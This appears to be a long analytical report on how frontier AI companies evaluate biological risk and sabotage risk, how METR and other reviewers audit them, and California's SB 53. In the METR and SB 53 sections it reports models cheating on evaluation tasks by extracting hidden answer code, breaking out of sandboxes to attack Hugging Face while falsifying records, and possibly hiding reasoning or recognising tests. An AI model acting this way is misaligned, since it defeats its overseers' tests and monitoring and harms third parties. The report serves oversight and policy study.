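But laboratory work also takes practice. If the novice can carry out only three-quarters of the correct advice, the chance of getting past each obstacle is 0.81 × 0.75, or about 61%. The chance of completing the project is then just over 8%, hardly higher than without the model. The same score could therefore mean a large risk or almost none, because a question set does not measure how much of the advice a novice can use.

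A low score would have been more informative. If the model's advice were right only 30% of the time, the novice would do worse following it than using the internet, however good their manual skills. This is why Righetti looked for clear failures. The conclusion still depends on whether the questions resemble the real obstacles, which only someone who knows the laboratory work can judge.

### Two critiques in June 2025

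By spring 2025, models were beating experts on several of these tests, yet companies mostly still concluded that their models were below the threshold. On June 9, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) criticized the companies for not explaining how they got from strong results to a conclusion of safety.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Its o3 model scored near the maximum on one of four biological tests and matched or beat experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested that o3 had the dangerous ability, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought otherwise. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human scores, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or safe even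 if it was stronger.

Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. That comparison could not rule out the dangerous ability in Sonnet 4, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have it. Stein-Perlman also noticed that Anthropic did not repeat an earlier warning about one group of tests. For a previous model, it had said these tests had become too easy to rule the ability out, but for Claude 4 it reported only that the models were below the threshold.

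As a remedy, he used his blog, AI Lab Watch, to ask companies to say how they interpreted each result and what result would change their minds. He thought this should be easy, unlike better elicitation or outside accountability.

Four days later, Ho and Berg published their review of eight companies. They were more concerned with the opposite inference, from high scores to real danger. Publicly described question sets had quickly become too easy, with the VCT the main exception, and they thought all of the sets fell well short of the complexity of real laboratory work. They considered a low score good evidence that a model added little risk, but called a high score "highly ambiguous".

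Ho and Berg could say even less about the private tests. In Anthropic's uplift trial, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and the company set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. If the scale stops at 100%, no model could reach the threshold. Stein-Perlman called the threshold "absurd", but it may have made sense, since Anthropic's card did not give the range of the scale. Publishing the maximum score would have cleared up the confusion with little risk.

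Ho and Berg also considered two objections from people who doubt the whole risk, that making a weapon takes physical skills nobody learns from text and that the equipment is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Company tests barely examined either obstacle. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had gone further and advised policymakers not to rely on or mandate assessments that lacked theoretical validity or methodological rigour. Ho and Berg accepted much of the criticism of the tests but thought the sceptics might overstate how much physical skill matters. They concluded that the tests neither showed nor ruled out that models could enable amateurs to make a biological weapon.

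As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no biological test results, so critics had no conclusions from such results to examine.

### STREAM and the missing conditions

Righetti and seven co-authors turned the checklist behind his 2024 critique into a reporting standard called STREAM (McCaslin et al., 2025). They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies before publishing it in August 2025. STREAM has 28 criteria for what a model report should disclose about chemical and biological question sets, such as the number of questions, the human baseline and the exact version of the model.

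One criterion addresses the inference that Righetti had criticized. For full credit, a company must state which scores would indicate that an ability is present or absent, and disclose whether it chose them before running the test. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, novices score 60% on an easy test, so a model that scores lower almost certainly lacks the ability, while one that scores higher needs further testing. A company that publishes such a rule in advance can't easily reinterpret a worrying score afterwards.

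STREAM assesses only how tests are reported, so a company could comply by running a useless test and describing it fully. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the company can instead show it to an independent body and include that body's confirmation in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question or full details of elicitation, and none specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, which is roughly what Stein-Perlman had asked for.

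They also showed how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI used a version of the VCT in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o1 and o3 scored 59%. When SecureBio, the test's developer, asked the models to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached their ceiling, which hid the improvement. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so this was not concealment. But a reader who did not know the test would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

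Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the three companies' safety teams and considered the teams' objections before publishing. The industry has accepted part of their argument. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that reports include one example question, with hazardous details removed, and describe the expertise of any human participants.

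### A trial in a real laboratory

None of this could show how much a novice gains from a model in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. Righetti was one of its two senior authors. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over the design.

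The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group with access to the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

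The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with AI help did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

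They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. It estimates that AI help makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help could reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it. The model gives about an 85% probability that the effect is positive.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. However, people who used the models more did no better on the cell task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

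The trial is good evidence against reading expert-level scores as a direct measure of danger. Participants had access to o3, which scored about twice as high as specialists on the VCT, and still gained little that the researchers could measure. They seem to have been closer to the novice in the invented example who can't use all the advice. Wrong advice was also a problem, since the models often recommended the wrong materials in one core task.

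The result is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Participants mostly used models from the generation of Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to those models when used by people with four hours of training in how to use them. Better models, better tools or more practised users could push the effect above that limit, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

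The setting also differed from a real attempt. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which removed some of the obstacles sceptics emphasise, but a determined group could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks. The trial tested only novices, while by 2026 the disputed claims were mostly about experts.

### Protection without proof

A company that can neither prove nor rule out a risk has to decide what to do in the meantime. In 2024, OpenAI gave o1-preview the benefit of the doubt. In May 2025, Anthropic instead put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, which Ho and Berg thought was largely justified. Two months later, OpenAI made a similar choice and treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

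Precaution is a reasonable response to ambiguous scores. It also partly answers Righetti and Stein-Perlman's criticism, because the company no longer needs to claim that a strong result shows a model is safe. But this works for only one threshold at a time, and the company faces the same difficulty at the next one.

Anthropic now has two biological and chemical thresholds. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a reader's notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model had probably crossed CB-1. Another page of the notes, *Section 2*, describes a shift from scores that rule an ability in or out towards an overall judgement of risk. This may be more honest when models get nearly everything right on the available tests, but it gives critics fewer definite claims to check.

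Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, which also covers Claude Mythos 5, concluded in June that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic had recently reworded that threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy replaced a description about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with a requirement that a model could effectively replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test appears harder to meet, because a model can help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace the best specialist in the field. Mythos 5 may be such a model, so the new wording could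 well have affected the result.

For other models, Anthropic argues by comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. This argument is stronger than it was for Sonnet 4 if Anthropic has already judged the more capable model to be below the relevant threshold. But it is only as reliable as that earlier judgement, which was close for Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic again treated a new model, Claude Opus 5, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

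gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that the lack of good measurements biases such decisions towards "not crossed". If a company needs evidence to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and no test can supply it, the model stays below by default. The article proposes intermediate warning levels. It also notes that Anthropic put protections in place for both thresholds regardless of its conclusion, so the bias did less harm in this case than it might have.

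An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* card, from September, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not cross CB-2. It objected that the finding depended too much on a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated design task, the reviewers estimated that human participants had two to ten times as many resources as the model, so the comparison could have understated the model's ability. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to assess for other risks.

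The precautionary argument is now used beyond biology, and in August OpenAI applied it to Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model refuses adversarial prompts on biology, violence and hacking when the company's additional filters are switched off. Half the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in training, so the model is less likely to have merely learned to recognise familiar tricks.

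Righetti asked a different question from the one these results address, which is whether a user can get dangerous help out of a model, regardless of what help the model is able to give. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that developers increasingly rely on safeguards to prevent this, but that there is no agreed way to judge whether they are effective.

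## What reviewers find when a company lets them in

Most critics of the companies' biological tests could read the scores but could not question the people who produced them. METR got that chance in August 2025, when Anthropic gave it a confidential draft of a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's summer 2025 models was very low but not fully negligible.

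### Two reports on sabotage

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below its next autonomy threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies.

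METR asked Anthropic how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes there, the reasoning becomes weaker evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. No outsider could have found this in the published documents, and Anthropic apparently did not know it until METR asked.

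Anthropic's redactions were small and covered topics like how it trains models and filters training data. METR thought the redactions were justified. The most important one hid Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. METR saw the estimate but could not verify it directly.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It fully accepted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed with two others. The first was that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, though Anthropic did not specify how complex. The second was that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought the tests behind this second claim were less reliable than Anthropic suggested, because the model might recognise them as tests.

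METR was somewhat more critical of the second report, on Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared five passages redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, but was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic had not studied in depth how often the model recognised that it was being tested or how this changed its behaviour. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught.

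METR's other main objection was to the staff survey that Anthropic used to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that none of 16 participants thought Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The sample was also small. If one employee in ten believed the model could do it, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time.

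In May, METR (2026) was harsher about another Anthropic document, the section on automated research in the company's February risk report. It found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Survey results again provided little evidence, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on this evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

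Some of these criticisms did not require confidential access, since the five changed answers were in the public system card for Opus 4.6. Access often led METR to drop or soften an objection. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that one test of covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in the report's other experiments.

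METR published separate reviews of the original and revised sabotage reports for Opus 4.6, so the public can check some of this. METR (2026) recommends the review of the original, which shows the problems Anthropic had not noticed or fixed by itself. Two significant issues and six minor ones no longer appeared in the second review.

### What OpenAI changed before releasing gpt-oss

METR reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b before the model's release in 2025. Anyone can download and retrain this model, so OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might and tested whether it became dangerous. OpenAI concluded that the retrained model still did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

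METR (2025) reviewed the method under narrow terms. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that improved its tests for catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the model. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. OpenAI may have counted one that METR classed as partly addressed.

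The review did improve the evidence. OpenAI fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated models' performance, then reran all the models. METR had focused on this test because OpenAI's o3 had already beaten experts on the other three biological tests, so ProtocolQA seemed especially important in determining whether a model counted as High.

The recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed was to give clear criteria for High, with reasons. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Stein-Perlman had asked companies much the same question from outside in June 2025, but METR got a fuller reply through its access.

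### One model, three time horizons

For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a version without its usual guardrails, and the model's raw written reasoning (METR, 2026). METR still could not establish the model's time horizon, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

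| How METR counted cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting cheating differently can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those five tasks are left out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. These tasks are therefore beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first method and within it under the other two.

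None of the methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it did not use. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends beyond five years of full-time human work. METR considered none of the figures robust. More access to the model would not have solved this, because the problem was that the tasks allowed cheating.

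METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The inference was reasonable, but it made the independent reviewer's conclusion partly dependent on the company's own figures.

METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" had detected misbehaviour. The following month, the same model took part in the Hugging Face attack during tests that OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover. This does not contradict what METR wrote about internal deployments, but a reviewer can know a model well without knowing which of the company's activities go unmonitored.

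### Access, timing, publication and money

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release comes too late and covers too little. Some of the worst dangers may arise during internal use, long before release. They may also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

In early 2026, METR ran a broader pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the industry-level report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

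| METR's work | What METR could examine | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers, one interview | Review before publication; Anthropic changed nothing |
| gpt-oss method, October 2025 | Draft paper, training details, test transcripts | Approval required; METR removed one reference |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers | General veto; METR reworded one minor point |
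| Industry-wide pilot, May 2026 | Four companies' best internal models, with raw reasoning | No approval right over the industry-level report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final model, version without guardrails, raw reasoning, questionnaire | Approval required; METR changed no conclusions |

The companies seem to have used these powers sparingly. Even an unused veto matters, because the public cannot be sure that the company would have allowed a damning review to be published. METR warned that its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was not "robust formal oversight", since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

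Timing affects both what a reviewer knows and what the review can change. The gpt-oss review came early enough to improve the tests before release. METR began its official review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report six days after the model came out, too late to influence the release. But the delay gave METR more evidence, and it wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without weeks of public use that had produced no major incident. By May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that its findings do not apply to that model.

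A reviewer's funding can also create a conflict of interest. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to turn down a company's money. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators working inside a developer should not have other significant business with it. Even a reviewer with outside funding isn't fully independent, because the developer still decides whom to let in.

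### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to employees'. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such "embedded" evaluators could in principle follow a model through training, see how staff use it and ask about anything that looks strange.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims from the developer, an approach drawn from auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. This gives evaluators something definite to test, but if the claims leave out a danger, evaluators who check only the claims may miss it too. Apollo also warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence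 on the company's decisions.

The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

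On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports that METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. This freedom should help METR find problems that OpenAI has not thought of. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work.

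Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and speak only to authorised employees. If an employee tells them something important, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, they can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions.

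In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation had no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

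The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the same of its own six-week pilot, which was due to start in early December. Transluce takes no payment, will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee. But it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack was not meant for release, so under these terms Transluce could have reported a problem with it to the committee but not to the public.

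## California's SB 53 and the White House accord

METR, Apollo and Transluce examine AI companies on terms the companies have agreed to, while California's SB 53, the first law of its kind in the United States, imposes mandatory duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The White House accord of September 2026 covers some of what the law misses, but it is voluntary.

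### What the law requires

SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

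- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

On a plain reading, this leaves out a hacker who closely directs a model. If the hacker did $2 billion in damage to a power company, the harm would be large enough to qualify, but the model would have acted under human supervision. A company can cover this case in its framework, as OpenAI does, but the law does not require it.

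| Subject | What the company must do | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one that covers ten topics, and follow it | What the company promises on each topic |
| Transparency report | Publish it no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model; large developers must summarise their risk assessments | When a modification is "substantial" |
| Internal use | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months (large developers) | Whether another schedule is "reasonable" |
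| Incidents | Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The company's first judgement that an event qualifies |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Reasonable mistakes made in good faith |
| Whistleblowers | Not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations; large developers must also provide an anonymous channel | Staff whose job is not managing these risks |

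The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

The law does close one gap from Google's case. Google could no longer open an "experimental" version of a model large enough to be covered to hundreds of millions of people and publish a safety report three weeks later. The law makes an exception for giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but a release to every free user is very unlikely to qualify. The Deep Think dispute would be harder to resolve, because each company describes in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial.

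### What critics found missing

Gallagher identifies three gaps in the law. It sets few minimum standards for a framework's content, provides no independent check that a company followed its framework, and does nothing to stop the company from weakening it.

Legislators knew about the lack of standards. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft said that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. That draft set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 100 deaths, so the final definition is stricter. But legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to make rules under the law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend updates to some of the definitions. The law requires a framework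 to describe, for instance, how the company uses third parties to assess risk, and OpenAI says that it "may" seek outside input.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex arose similarly, when a watchdog group read a system card and went public. Whistleblowers could find information missing from system cards, but SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an agent reaching the internet might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

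A company that weakens its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change, so the public may learn of it up to a month late. The law does not require the justification to be good. xAI could therefore delete its limit on lying in June 2026.

Gallagher also considers the penalty too small to deter anyone. She put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes. Total fines could be larger than that comparison suggests, since the law does not specify how to count violations, and the damage to a company's reputation from a finding that it had broken its own safety rules could outweigh the fine.

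Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, defends the lack of prescribed content. Gallagher reports his argument that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead instead. The history of the tests partly supports this view. If California had written the best biological question sets of 2024 into law, companies might still be running them long after they had become too easy for the models. xAI's limit on lying did become enforceable, and it was a poor measure of the danger.

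His argument works best against fixed tests and scores. A requirement to assess a model before staff use it widely, or to give notice before weakening a safeguard, would not go out of date so quickly. His argument also does not justify the lack of an independent check, since an auditor can examine whether a company kept its promises, whatever they are.

Gallagher agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't think the companies should either. She points to financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways to achieve them. No such institution exists yet, and one would have to find experts who don't depend on the companies.

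### OpenAI's framework for the law

SB 53 lets a company write a separate compliance document, as Anthropic did in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 and designated it as the company's framework under the law. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

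For dangerous hacking ability, Tier 2 in the newer document closely resembles High in the older Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 closely resembles Critical. But the Preparedness Framework requires specific safeguards at High and a halt in development at Critical, whereas the newer document attaches no particular safeguards to its tiers. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is unlikely to recur under the newer document because it contains no equivalent rule.

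The newer document is broader in that it has tiers for loss of control. A Tier 2 model, for example, can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

California may still have some legal power over the Preparedness Framework. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a company says about managing catastrophic risk, including statements outside the framework the law requires. If OpenAI broke a promise in the Preparedness Framework while publicly claiming to keep it, the state could perhaps sue over that claim. The new framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment, so a lawyer might argue that the appendix is binding too.

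The state could also check the new document's factual claims. OpenAI writes that the environments around its frontier models are "continuously monitored" and that models run in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited outgoing connections. Less than two months later, its models escaped from tests on which its reasoning monitors were not running. The claims may still be true, since security monitoring need not include reading a model's reasoning, and a sandbox can exist and still fail. Unlike a promise of "appropriate" measures, these claims could be confirmed or refuted from internal records.

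### Incidents that nobody had to report

The law's reporting rule had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and other companies disclosed similar breakouts. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that none of these incidents triggered the law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state also considered the Hugging Face attack to fall below the reporting threshold.

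The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

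Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and harm from a catastrophic risk means harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The deception clause comes closest to applying. A lawyer could argue that it required OpenAI to report the incident, because the agents had falsified some records and the tests were meant to measure hacking, not deception. The argument is weakest on the clause's last condition, because it is hard to show that such small-scale falsification materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

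This is a gap when judged by the law's own aims. Legislators wrote in its findings that incident reports should help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Hundreds of agents attacking another company without being told to seems a clear example. In another finding, they described incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", so legislators, like the companies, may have been thinking mainly about released models.

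To notice the problem in 2025, people needed some idea of what models might soon do. Requiring death or injury sounds reasonable to someone who imagines loss of control as a single disaster, but much less so to someone who expects models to break into computers first. Such break-ins may hurt nobody, yet they are the warnings a government would most want. According to Pho, Wiener says Newsom made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower law.

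Even a reported incident would stay mostly out of public view. According to CalMatters (2025), the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the versions shared with legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. A critic could learn from it whether incidents are becoming more common, but probably not which company's rules had failed.

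On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed that developers monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This monitoring rule would have covered the July tests. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal security. But a duty to monitor does not by itself require a company to report its findings to the state, so California would probably also have to widen its definition of a reportable incident.

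### Auditors and other states

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published on November 10 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examines how to put SB 53 into practice. Ziosi and her co-authors describe the law as a response to a dilemma, because rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed. The law lets companies design their own practices but makes them disclose evidence that the government can check and use in later policy.

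California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort information about incidents. The level of detail required could matter a great deal. The law requires a company to describe how it approaches each topic, and the state could argue that a bare promise of "appropriate" safeguards doesn't describe an approach. That argument might get the state more specific frameworks without new legislation, though a court might reject it.

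Ziosi and her co-authors also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some contributors have since changed employers, according to the report. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the state's Office of Emergency Services, and Ball, who was an adviser, is at OpenAI.

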